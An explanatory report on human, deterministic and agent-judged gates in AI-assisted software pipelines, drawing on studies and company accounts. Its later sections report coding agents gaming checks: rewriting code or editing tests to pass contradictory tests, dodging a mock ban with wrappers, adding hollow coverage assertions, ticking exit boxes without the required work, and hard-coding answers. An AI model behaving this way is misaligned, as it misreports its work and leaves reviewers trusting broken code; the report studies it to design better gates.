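# Human checkpoints, deterministic gates and agent-judged gates in AI-assisted software pipelines

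## What gates and checkpoints are, and why AI-written code strains them

A software pipeline is the series of steps that carries an edit to a program's source code from its author's machine to the program's users. Teams place gates along the way, and at each gate fixed code that runs tests, a language model that reads the edit, or a person decides whether the edit can move forward. For decades people wrote nearly all the edits, and their colleagues usually had time to read them. AI agents (language models that open files, edit them and run commands with little supervision) now write most of the code on some teams, and they produce it faster than people can read it. Anyone who builds a pipeline for such a team has to decide what each gate lets through and whether code, a model or a person makes that decision.

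### One change from edit to release

Suppose an online shop calculates sales tax before subtracting the customer's discount, although the law requires tax only on the discounted price. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent works in a repository, which stores the program's code and its history, and edits on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared main version alone. It rewrites one function, adds a test and submits the two together as one change. Meta calls this a diff, and the code-hosting service GitHub calls it a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code from one branch into another. Each pull request has a page with the discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automated checks and a line-by-line comparison of the code.

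Submitting the change starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of every change. A server compiles the shop's code with the change applied and runs the test suite, usually along with a type checker, which catches errors such as text where a number belongs, and a linter, which flags common mistakes and style violations. Code can pass all these checks and still do the wrong thing. Unit tests exercise small pieces of code in isolation, and Farley (2007), in *The Deployment Pipeline*, warned that they can end up proving only that the code is the solution its developers envisaged, whether or not it meets the requirements. If the agent has misread the tax rule, its new test will probably contain the same misreading, and CI will pass.

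The change then goes to review, where a reader approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. The reader may be a colleague or a reviewing agent, which is an agent whose only task is to examine work produced by a person or another agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) explains that review both finds defects before they ship and keeps the team familiar with its own code. A reviewing agent can take over much of the work of finding defects, but it does little to keep the team familiar with the code unless people read what it writes.

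A repository's settings determine whether a reviewer's verdict can block a merge. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, many repositories require at least one approving review and a pass on every required check, and the merge button stays disabled until a change has both. These requirements form a blocking gate, while a reviewing agent whose comments the author may ignore is an advisory gate.

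Once the tax fix has its approvals, the developer merges it into the main version (Meta calls this landing). Busy teams use a merge queue before this step to rerun the checks on the latest main version with the change applied. Two changes that each pass alone can still break the program together.

Customers may not see the merged fix yet. Moving work from one stage to the next is called promotion, whether from a plan to code or from merged code to release. The shop might release the new calculation behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on for chosen users, and watch the totals on a few hundred orders. If the totals are wrong, the team can turn the flag off or revert the change by undoing the merge. Catching the error early limits the blast radius, the amount of harm a wrong change does, to a few hundred incorrect invoices instead of a month of them.

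The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a longer version of this path. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the edit without having seen the first agent's session. CI, an agent review and a separate security review follow, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then assigns each change a risk tier, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public gets it.

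### The kinds of gate and the errors they make

A deterministic gate uses fixed code to decide whether a change passes. Examples include tests, type checks and path rules, such as a rule that blocks any edit to the payments folder until the payments team approves it. Anyone can read the rule, and running it takes little compute, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down.

An agent-judged gate uses a language model to review the work and decide whether it passes. A reviewing agent could compare the shop's new function with the tax rule in the task description and report a mismatch, even though every test passes. But it may give different verdicts on the same change in two runs, and it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code.

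A human checkpoint is a gate where a named person must make the decision. For the tax fix, this might be the engineer who owns the checkout code and remembers that gift cards follow a different rule, which isn't recorded anywhere in the repository. That engineer can also be held responsible for the outcome. But people read slowly, and a tired reviewer with forty changes waiting may approve some without reading them.

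Any of these gates can let a defective change through (a false pass) or stop a sound one (a false block). Making a gate stricter usually reduces false passes but increases false blocks, so the right setting depends on how much harm each would do. A false pass on the wording of a help page does almost no harm if the team can revert it in minutes, but one on a command that deletes customer records may do irreversible damage. False blocks waste time and lead authors to distrust the gate and look for ways around it.

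Teams usually measure false passes by the revert rate, the share of merged changes that they later undo. This rate is easy to collect, but it misses defects that nobody has noticed and defects that the team fixed with a further change. False blocks are even harder to count, because the author of a blocked change tends to rework and resubmit it whether or not it needed the work.

### Stage-gates and deployment pipelines

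Manufacturers and product managers used gates well before software teams automated them. The best-known version comes from the management scholar Robert Cooper, whose *Stage-gate systems* (1990) described product development as a series of work stages with a quality check between them. Trott, Baxter and colleagues, in *The changing context of innovation management*, trace the idea to quality control in factories and to the staged reviews NASA used to manage its contractors in the 1960s. Each gate is a human checkpoint. In *The Stage-Gate Product Innovation System*, senior managers meet at the gate to make a "go/kill" decision, which either moves the project to its next stage or ends it.

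The method drew complaints about delays, which are also familiar in code review. Cooper conceded that projects had to wait at each gate until every task was complete, and that stages could hardly overlap. Later versions allowed conditional approvals, which Cooper called fuzzy gates and which resemble merging a change behind a feature flag. They also allowed shorter routes for smaller projects, similar to risk tiers for code changes. Trott and colleagues still doubt that any rearrangement of stages and gates suits highly uncertain work, where a team may need to change the basic concept halfway. In software, that objection applies more to planning a product than to single changes, which are small and easy to redo.

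Farley's deployment pipeline moved the gates into code. Each time a developer submits a change, the system treats the result as a candidate for release and sends it through a sequence of gates, each of which adds confidence in it. The first, the check-in gate, compiles the code and runs the unit tests with a few broader ones. It has to be fast because the developer is waiting for the result. The acceptance gate then runs slower tests of the whole system while the developer goes on to other work, and the deployment system refuses any candidate that fails there. Candidates that pass a gate up to this point move on automatically. After that, in most of the projects Farley knew, people chose which candidates went on to manual testing, performance testing or live use.

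Continuous deployment and continuous delivery differ in how much of that last choice people keep. Under continuous deployment, every change that passes the pipeline goes live automatically. Under continuous delivery, as the entry *Continuous Delivery* on the programmer Martin Fowler's website explains, the team can release at any time but may choose not to, usually because the business prefers a slower pace.

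Farley's design let developers move on after the check-in gate only because it assumed the team would watch each candidate through the later gates and fix whatever failed. An agent that submits a change and ends its session does not watch the later gates unless someone has built that duty into the pipeline.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) combines the two traditions. Its system leads a coding agent through phases, as in Cooper's model, and ordinary testable code decides each transition. Madatha argues that one unpredictable component cannot be trusted to control another. This principle is attractive for permissions and the order of steps, where a rule can state exactly what counts as a violation. Applied generally, it would also rule out human reviewers, who are unpredictable too but have caught defects for decades. The paper's tests confirm that the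 mechanisms enforce their rules when someone injects a violation, but they don't measure whether developers who use the system ship better software.

### What happens when the volume rises

Anthropic has published the steepest growth figures. Anthropic (2026) reports that the company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 into its monorepo, the single large repository that much of its engineering shares, and more than 30,000 a day as of September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 3,000 on a weekday in late May, about 17,000 in early September, and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The September figure therefore appears to match the busiest day on the chart, while the May figure is a monthly average. Comparing weekdays, the rise is closer to sixfold than twelvefold. Anthropic also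 replaced pull requests with its own review system during those months, so a change in September may not be the same size as one in May.

Even at the lower estimate, people could not feasibly read every change. If a careful review took ten minutes, 2,500 changes would take about 52 people a full eight-hour day, 17,000 would take about 350 people, and 30,000 would take 625.

Higher volume strains automated gates as well. Anthropic now says its bottleneck is source control, builds and CI rather than writing code. Its CI system makes about 25 million copies of the code a day, or more than 800 for every merged change even on the peak day for merges. Error rates that were tolerable at the old volume also become a problem. Suppose, with rates invented for illustration, that one change in a hundred is defective, and that a gate misses one defective change in five and wrongly stops one sound change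 in fifty. At 2,500 changes a day, it lets 5 defects through and stops about 50 sound changes. At 30,000, it lets 60 defects through and stops nearly 600 sound changes. About seven in ten of the changes it stops are sound, and a person or an agent has to sort them from the defective ones.

Companies smaller than Anthropic report the same trend. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how the company, which sells software for monitoring other software, roughly doubled its merges on peak weekdays within a year with the help of AI.

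A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, provides broader but weaker evidence. Kerner (2026) reported the results in November in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. The survey drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. Half said that developers were opening at least 25 percent more pull requests than before they adopted AI tools, and 67 percent said that pull requests had grown larger. Review capacity was named as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery by 45 percent. While 38 percent said that reviews had become slower, 25 percent said that they had become faster.

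The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from the finding that review is the bottleneck. The answers are also impressions, not backed by measurements of review times or defects. They are more useful as evidence of how people review. Of the respondents, 82 percent said developers still check most or all AI-written code by hand before it merges. Yet 58 percent said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests, which repeats CI's work more slowly. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's blast radius, and 68 percent said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

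In the same survey, 47 percent said their organisations already rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Since 82 percent also report review by hand, many teams must be using agents as extra reviewers alongside people. Review standards have not kept up. Only 14 percent reported clearly defined and consistently applied rules for reviewing AI-written code, and 24 percent said their organisations track no review metrics, which leaves those teams unable to tell whether their gates make more errors than they did a year ago.

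Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an earlier gate has disappeared too. Product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code because engineering time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into a pull request, and everything piles up at review. Gill proposes sorting changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them, and sending edits to payment logic, access rules or database structure to an engineer who owns that area.

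Wang and co-authors, who work on a team where Claude writes about 90 percent of the code, reach a similar position. They argue that knowing whether a human has read a change is a poor substitute for knowing what could go wrong with it and which check would catch the problem. They add that reading less code saves no time if the team spends those hours repairing problems that the checks missed. A team that builds a pipeline this way has to work out which decisions it can write down as rules, which need judgement that a language model can supply, and which need a person.

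## Dividing the work into stages with one task per agent

If one agent takes the tax fix from a chat message to a finished change in a single session, the code is the first thing anyone else can check. By then, any misreading of the tax rule is already in both the function and its test. A team that divides the work into stages can check the agent's interpretation of the rule before any code depends on it. Each stage starts from a saved artefact, such as a specification or a set of code edits, and produces another. The next stage begins once the new artefact meets a stated exit condition.

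### Artefacts and exit conditions

In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC (software development lifecycle) playbook*, every stage ends when someone commits an artefact to version control, and the next stage begins by reading it. Its worked example is an insurer whose customers phone to ask about the status of their claims. An employee describes the problem to Claude, which asks about users and limits and writes the answers into a file called intent.md, recording the problem, the outcome the employee wants, constraints (such as adding no new personal data to the customer portal) and open questions.

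Claude expands the accepted intent into spec.md, a specification that follows the company's written policies on security, branding and compliance. Claude also flags any policies that conflict. An engineer then has Claude write plan.md in a mode that lets it read the code but not edit it. The plan names the files to change, the order of work, the main risk (a service that accepts only 50 requests a second) and the tests that will prove the result.

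| Stage | Reads | Writes | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A conversation, ticket or incident alert | intent.md | The product owner accepts it |
| Specification | intent.md and the company's policies | spec.md | The product owner accepts it after settling flagged concerns with each policy's owner |
| Plan | spec.md and the codebase | plan.md | An engineer accepts it, or a technical lead if the risk is high |
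| Code | plan.md | Code and tests | The tests in the plan pass |
| Review | The change and plan.md | Review findings | A code owner approves the change |

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a review stage in which every change gets the same automated passes, and people judge whether it does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic advises running each step by hand at first. Once a team trusts a step, accepting its output can start the next one automatically. For instance, merging intent.md can launch a job that drafts the specification.

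An exit condition is useful only if two people would agree on whether the work meets it. Anthropic's standard for a plan is that an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. That standard suits agents because the next agent usually hasn't seen the conversation either. For later stages, *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) suggests conditions such as a CI run that passes every policy check and a rollback procedure that someone has verified.

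The saved files also show where work moves on from a stage too early. If spec.md keeps changing after the first commit of plan.md, people are still settling requirements while the agent builds. Anthropic uses those late edits to measure rework. The files are useful only if they stay accurate, so whoever departs from the plan while coding should update plan.md in the same commit.

There is little evidence so far that this structure produces better software. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (Martin and Schwander, 2026) surveyed students who had used a six-phase version of it for a semester project. Of the 34 invited, 13 completed the survey. All 13 agreed that writing a specification first had made them sharpen their requirements, and 10 said the process had improved their result. Nearly all were beginners or had only basic programming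 knowledge, and the study had no comparison group.

Eight of the nine students who answered a question about shortening a phase said they had done so, for reasons including time pressure, effort and the low risk of the task. Several thought the full process was too much for small changes, and two asked for an official lighter version. If a team doesn't define a shorter process for changes like the tax fix, people will probably invent their own.

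### Constraining an agent to one task

Dividing the work into stages lets each agent have a single job. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how Anthropic divides the work on a submitted change among three agents. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward works on failing checks and reviewers' comments, and Claude Approvals handles the approval decision. An agent with a single job still needs a clearly limited scope. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one reviewer on the Claude Code team spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Instructing it to report only problems that the change introduces or exposes would probably have prevented much of that.

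The agent should also have only the tools its job requires. Madatha assigns each agent to one of five tiers. Agents that explore or review code can read and search it but can't edit files or run commands. Documentation agents can write only inside named folders, while coding agents can edit files and run commands. The installer rejects any agent definition that lists a tool above the agent's tier. Enforcement while the agent runs depends on the product. When Madatha wrote in June 2026, Claude Code rejected calls to any tool outside an agent's list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro did little or nothing to enforce the list. Before relying on such a list, a team should test it by having an agent try a forbidden tool.

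Some restrictions limit which files an agent can edit. An agent that can edit both the tax function and its test can make the test pass by weakening it. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends committing the test first, then preventing edits to test files during the fix with a hook, a script that runs automatically before an agent's action and can block it. Osmani notes that Claude Code's `/ship` command, which submits a change and manages it afterwards, will not commit edits to files that hold agent instructions or CI settings. A person has to commit those.

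A reviewing agent should start with a fresh context, without having read the session in which another agent wrote the code. That session contains the writing agent's reasons for thinking the code is right, and language models tend to agree with what they read. The reviewer still needs the specification, because otherwise it can judge only whether the code is consistent with itself. If both agents use the same model, a fresh context does not remove the blind spots they share. The blogger paddo (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's process in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, because every reviewer in it is Claude.

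Finally, an agent needs a limit on retries, after which the work goes to someone else. paddo reports that one of the Claude Code team's changes went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Madatha also sets a default limit of three, citing research in which language models became much less effective at debugging within two or three attempts.

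*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) uses a less strict rule in its eight-phase method for AI-assisted development. A program counts failed test runs for which the agent has recorded no diagnosis, and blocks further runs once the count passes a small threshold. The count resets when the agent names a cause or a run passes. This lets an agent continue while it is making progress, but it also lets an agent continue by naming one wrong cause after another, which a fixed cap would prevent.

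### Why a program should hold the state

A pipeline needs a record, called its state, of which stage the work has reached, which exit conditions it has met and how many attempts the agent has used. If an agent keeps this record in its own context, the record may be lost when the session ends, and the agent can declare a condition met when it isn't.

Moreira saw that failure in practice. The method runs as an extension to several coding assistants, and in most versions the agent can only request a move to the next phase. A state machine, a program with a fixed list of phases and permitted moves, then allows or blocks the move. The version for GitHub Copilot had no hooks, and by Moreira's estimate most of the enforcement did nothing. The model reported that it had met the criteria, and no other part of the system could overrule it. Moreira withdrew that version in May 2026. This is one uncontrolled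 observation by the method's author, although it counts against the author's own product.

Moving the state into a program does not help if the program only records what the agent claims. In Moreira's early versions, each exit condition was a box for the agent to tick. One phase required a table of design criticisms, and agents ticked the box in project after project even though the table was almost always missing. Moreira then made some conditions depend on a file, and the program blocks the agent from moving on until that file exists and is not empty. Other conditions depend on an event that a separate process must observe. For example, an agent cannot leave the testing phase without a record of a passing test run, and it has no tool for writing that record itself.

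The new check wrongly blocked work in 4 of 12 test projects because the program failed to register test runs that had passed. The agents got past it by entering the genuine output by hand, which they disclosed, but the program would also have accepted invented output. Moreira traced part of the problem to two design mistakes that other teams can avoid. The program interpreted the printed text of a test run instead of using the exit code, the number a command returns to signal success or failure. It also treated runs it had not seen as failed runs.

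A program can check that a review exists, but not whether it is any good. So the software company Rewind, as described in its *Review is the bottleneck now*, has a language model produce the findings on a change and a small, tested program convert them into a decision.

### A phase-gated control plane

Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, has seven active phases: specification, design, implementation, testing, review, security and finalising. A program records the current phase in a file, and agents run a command to start or end a phase. A phase can start only after the previous one has ended, and it can end only when every specialist agent it requires has provided a receipt.

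Suppose the online shop put its tax fix through this system. An agent would first write a specification with acceptance criteria, which are checkable statements such as "a $100 order with a $20 discount is taxed on $80". For more critical work, the program keeps this phase open until a separate agent has reviewed the specification. A person then approves the text, and the system stores its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact wording. Any later edit produces a different hash, so a check can reveal that an agent is building from an unapproved version.

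A person must approve the design too. During implementation, the coding agent registers each file it edits under the acceptance criterion that the file serves. The program then scans the added lines for patterns from known attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it, and the phase can't end until the scan is clean. After testing, review and the security phase, a person reviews the work before release, and a person also makes the final decision to merge. These two decisions and the approvals of the specification and the design are the system's four human gates.

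If a person rejects the work, the program logs the time and the reviewer's identity and sends the work back. It also resets the attempt count, which is capped at three, because the rejection gives the agent a new instruction. The cap therefore limits only the attempts between human decisions, so a feature that people keep rejecting could be retried indefinitely.

The coding agent fills in the register that links files to criteria, which Madatha acknowledges is a weak point. If the agent edits a file without registering it, the next check flags the file as outside the approved scope, but only after the edit. The receipts show that a reviewer ran, but they give little information about how well it read. Madatha has not measured how much time the gates add. Four human decisions may be reasonable for a large feature, but for the tax fix they would take far longer than the edit.

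### The Claude Code team's pipeline

Madatha's system requires people at fixed points. The Claude Code team's flow, which Wang and co-authors described in October 2026, runs automated checks first and brings people in according to risk. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the change's author, without increasing reverts or incidents. It tracks how many human approvals and comments each change gets and how long the change waits for a person.

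Before submission, Claude shows the output of its own checks, and a second agent reviews the edit in a fresh context. Some checks, such as comparing a screen with its design, have no ready-made tool. In Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026), developers write these manual checks into skills, instruction files that the agent follows.

**CI and agent review.** CI runs the tests on several platforms and packages the program, and any failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each suspected bug. The system then ranks the findings that pass the vote by severity. Voting should reduce the number of merges blocked by mistake, but it can also discard a real bug that only one agent understood. Unresolved findings from this review or the separate security review block the merge.

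The risk-tier classifier can require approval from zero, one or two people, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. paddo's list of these parts includes billing, the automatic updater and the CI files.

**Merging, release and recovery.** A change that clears the merge queue goes first to Anthropic's employees, behind a flag, then to customers on the "latest" channel, who get updates early, and later to those on the "stable" channel. The change's author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can quickly turn off a flag, revert a broken build, or correct the fault with a further change ("fix forward").

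A feature flag can disable a feature without a new build if the flag controls all of the faulty code. In a program that customers install, a revert takes effect only when they update. Neither a flag nor a revert can restore data that the faulty version has deleted.

Someone also has to monitor the change throughout the pipeline. Farley assumed that developers using his deployment pipeline would monitor their work through the later gates, and `/ship` gives part of that duty to an agent. According to Osmani, the agent monitors a submitted change for up to seven days and works on failed checks, merge conflicts and review comments. It stops when someone merges or closes the change, so the author and the on-call engineer are responsible for monitoring after a merge.

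From June to September 2026, the team's merged changes more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, there would have been 20 percent more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

This before-and-after comparison also can't isolate what caused the fall in the revert rate, because other things changed in the same months. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. An engineer on the team said it changed their daily work, according to *How Claude Mythos and Fable Are Changing Development*, a blog post by the vendor Unimon. Willison (2026) reported in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that by July a Slack-based agent called Claude Tag was landing 65 percent of the team's product-engineering changes. Better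 models might have lowered the revert rate under the old review process too.

The mix of changes may also have shifted. If agents now submit many small fixes that nobody had time for before, the share of changes reverted would fall even if risky changes failed as often as before. The revert count also omits faults that the team handled with a flag or a further change, and defects in September's changes had only a few weeks to surface before the team published its figures on October 15. Even if the process did reduce reverts, the figures don't show which of its layers were responsible.

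### What extra stages cost

Moreira considers gates worthwhile when their combined burden is smaller than that of the errors they would prevent. Teams rarely have the defect records to calculate this, but they can estimate how much context a stage loses, how much delay it adds and how many tokens it uses. Tokens are the units of text AI companies charge for when customers use their models.

Each handover passes on only what someone wrote down, and later stages can fail to follow even written decisions. In four cases across Moreira's 12 projects, the finished software broke a commitment from an earlier phase. One design assumed that the program would process its input piece by piece, but the program's memory use grew with the size of the input. Another assumed a single thread, but the framework ran several. The developers found all four by luck, for example through a test of something else.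 Moreira concluded that a design assumption is safe only if some test would fail when the software breaks it.

Context also gets lost between people. One student surveyed by Martin and Schwander described how a developer would agree on a change with an agent in one session, but the decision would never reach other team members' agents. Shared files prevent this only if someone updates them after each decision.

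The delay depends mostly on whether a stage waits for a person. A Code Review run takes about 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, so three rounds take about an hour plus the time for fixes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the company's median wait for a first review was often hours before it built its own AI reviewer. If each of Madatha's four human gates took three hours, a feature would spend 12 working hours waiting for people.

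Each additional agent with a fresh context increases token use because it has to read the specification and the relevant code again. Anthropic puts the average cost of one Code Review run at $15 to $25. It reported 2,500 changes a day to its monorepo in May, so one run per change would cost $37,500 to $62,500 a day. Code Review limits the expense by giving large or complex changes more agents and a deeper reading, and trivial ones a light pass.

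## Gates fixed in code: what they catch and what they miss

Running the tests on a small change usually costs a few cents of computing time, far less than an agent review. A team can therefore run its deterministic gates after every edit and save the expensive reviewers for changes that pass. The value of a pass depends on the type of gate.

### What each type can establish

A formatting check compares a file with the layout a standard formatter would give it. This spares reviewers arguments about indentation, but a pass doesn't show anything about what the code does. A type checker covers every possible run of the program. In a strictly typed language, code that passes will never multiply a customer's name by a tax rate. The shop's tax error would still get through, because the full price and the discounted price are both numbers. To catch it, the team could declare the two prices as separate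 types and write the tax function to accept only a discounted price.

Tests run the code and compare the result with an expected one. Passing a test on the shop's $100 order with a $20 discount shows that the code handles that order correctly, but is only indirect evidence about an order with a gift card.

Static analysis examines code without running it, by tracing how values could move through the program. It can report that text from a search box could reach a database command unfiltered, even if no test tries that route. No analyser can answer such questions exactly for every program, so designers have to accept some missed faults, false alarms or both.

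A banned-pattern rule searches for a construct the team has prohibited, such as a password written into the code. A pass shows only that the construct does not appear in the form the rule describes. Path and size limits check which folders a change touches and how many lines it alters, but not what the code does. They help a team decide who should look at a change, but they are poor guides to risk on their own, because a one-character edit to a tax rate can do more harm than a renaming that touches 400 files.

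A machine-checked proof, like a type check, covers every input, but the team chooses the statement to prove. For the shop, that statement might be that the taxable amount of every order equals the price minus the discount. A small program called a kernel checks each step of the proof. This gives the strongest guarantee of any gate, provided the team chose the statement it needed.

### Why a fixed verdict is useful

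A deterministic gate returns the same verdict every time it checks the same change in the same environment. Chen and Cheng (2026) explain in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* why this matters when an agent repairs its own work. If verdicts varied between runs, the number of violations would no longer show whether the repairs were making progress. Their pipeline stops and hands the problem to a person when that number fails to fall for three rounds. Teams have to keep their gates consistent, since a test that reads the clock or calls a network service may fail on code that passed an hour earlier.

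People can also dispute a written rule and see who last changed it. An explanation in a code comment can't change the gate's result, though it might sway a language model or a hurried colleague. An agent can pass only by changing the code, or by editing the gate if the team has left it editable.

### From an instruction to a gate at Salesforce

Sharma and Garrote's *Maintaining Code Quality at Agent Speed* describes a rule against mocks in tests that began as an instruction to coding agents. Mocks are stand-ins for real components, and the agents on Salesforce's Agent Fabric team kept writing tests that relied on them. A mock payment service might answer "paid" to every request, so a test that uses it can pass even if the code can't communicate with the real service. The team told the agents not to use mocks, but the agents complied only some of the time. An instruction is part of the agent's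 context, and it can be lost when the system summarises a long session.

The team replaced the request with a check that fails the build when a pull request contains a prohibited pattern. That stopped the obvious violations, but Sharma and Garrote warn that agents respond to a ban on mocks by writing thin wrappers that do the same job under another name. When told to increase test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run), agents add assertions that run the extra lines without checking their logic.

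The team uses mutation testing to find such empty tests. A tool deliberately breaks the code, for example by reversing a comparison or deleting a line, and then reruns the tests. If they still pass, they were not checking that part of the code. This exposed real defects that the suite would otherwise have missed. Sharma and Garrote report no counts of violations before or after the gate, so their account supports the claim that the gate reduces violations but does not show by how much.

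### A pipeline with 28 blocking gates

Chen and Cheng took the approach much further. They had Claude models write the server side of a program for managing Scrum projects (Scrum is a method of planning work in short cycles). Whenever the gates changed, they deleted the code and had a model generate it again from 64 specifications. Each version, about 24,000 lines long, has to pass 28 blocking gates:

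- One gate checks the specifications themselves for format and consistency.
- One runs about 1,300 tests twice, first with data in memory and then with a real database.
- Eighteen compare the code and tests for each operation with its specification.
- Seven check that related operations fit together.
- One applies 188 rules about how the team writes code. For example, business logic must not read the system clock directly, because tests that depend on the current time can give different results from day to day.

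Some of the eighteen comparison gates trace each data field from the web request to the database. If a service never reads a field that the user filled in, each file can still look correct by itself, and only a check of the whole chain reveals the loss. Chen and Cheng added several of these gates after finding such defects late in a rebuild. Like the Salesforce team, they had started with written instructions alone and kept seeing the same violations.

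None of the 28 verdicts uses a language model. An optional review uses models to check whether the code reflects the intent of the specification beyond the points that the gates can compute. Three models from different vendors compare the code with the specification, and another model settles their disagreements. The findings go to a person and never block a change. The review has run too little to show what it adds. Chen and Cheng leave people to judge whether the specification itself suits the world in which the software will run.

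They also acknowledge a gap between the specification and the tests. A language model turns each written scenario into a test, and the gates check only the test's form, such as whether it mentions the values in the scenario. If the program and its test share a misreading of the specification, as with the shop's tax rule, both can pass every gate. Mutation testing does not catch this error, because a test written for the wrong tax will also fail when a tool breaks the code. The suite's mutation testing score of 95 to 100 percent therefore does not show whether the tests match the specification.

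The scripts behind the gates, with their own tests, total about 130,000 lines, more than five times the length of the code they check. That may be worthwhile for a team that regenerates its code often or builds several systems in the same style. The evidence comes from a single project, in which the main author of the rules was also the expert on what the software should do. The project had no controlled comparison with a lighter set of gates.

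### Passing the tests without solving the problem

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the most direct measurement of what tests miss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 of the changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

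The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore counted a 68 percent acceptance rate as a score of 100, so a model with a rate of 34 percent scored 50. On this scale, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than when judged by the maintainers, who would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some rejections concerned style and project conventions, which a team could partly write down as rules. In other cases, the change had passed the tests even though it broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue.

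The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. Each agent also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, and the maintainers had no CI results. The figures are therefore better evidence of how reliable a pass is than of how useful agents are in a team that sends work back for correction.

An agent can also pass a test in a way the test's author would reject, such as by adding a line that returns the expected answer for the test's exact input. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) counts these cases by altering tests to contradict the written task, so any agent that passes them must have violated the specification. GPT-5 passed the altered tests on 76 percent of tasks.

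Ozer and Nti (2026) applied the method to newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task called for a function that recognises palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but one of its tests passed only if the function rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agent to follow the specification, said that the task counted as accepted when all tests passed, and forbade edits to the test file. An honest agent would leave one test failing and report the conflict. Each model made 120 attempts, under varying degrees of pressure and with or without a warning that a person would audit its edits.

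| Model | Attempts that cheated | Edited the test file | Rewrote the solution to fit the bad test | Cheating attempts that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
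| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 | 70 |

Locking the test file would have blocked the method used in only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts. In the other 440, the agent changed its own code, which any coding agent is allowed to do. The agent's final report often didn't help a reviewer spot the cheating, because "all tests pass" was literally true.

These rates don't represent everyday work, because real test suites seldom contradict their specifications on purpose. The instructions were also ambiguous. Ozer and Nti then told the agents that the specification takes priority, and that they should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. With that addition, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. A team can easily add the same instruction, and tests that no longer match the requirements are common enough to make it worthwhile.

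How a team describes its gate also affects how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. Four of 68 agents cheated when told nothing about acceptance, compared with 30 of 68 when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, although Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. A codebase also records accepted work, so a cheat that gets past a gate once may become an example for later agents.

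Deliberate tricks account for little of the problem on larger programs. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 systems, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a user would. Their programs passed nearly all the visible tests. But one program for a database task passed every visible test and only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each type of query separately and they could not work together. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

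Zhao and colleagues label this whole gap reward hacking, which means earning a good score without meeting the goal behind it. The label fits one supposed compiler, a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. But most of the gap came from ordinary failures to make features work together or to handle unusual cases. The visible tests missed both kinds of failure, which matters more for judging a gate than the difference between them.

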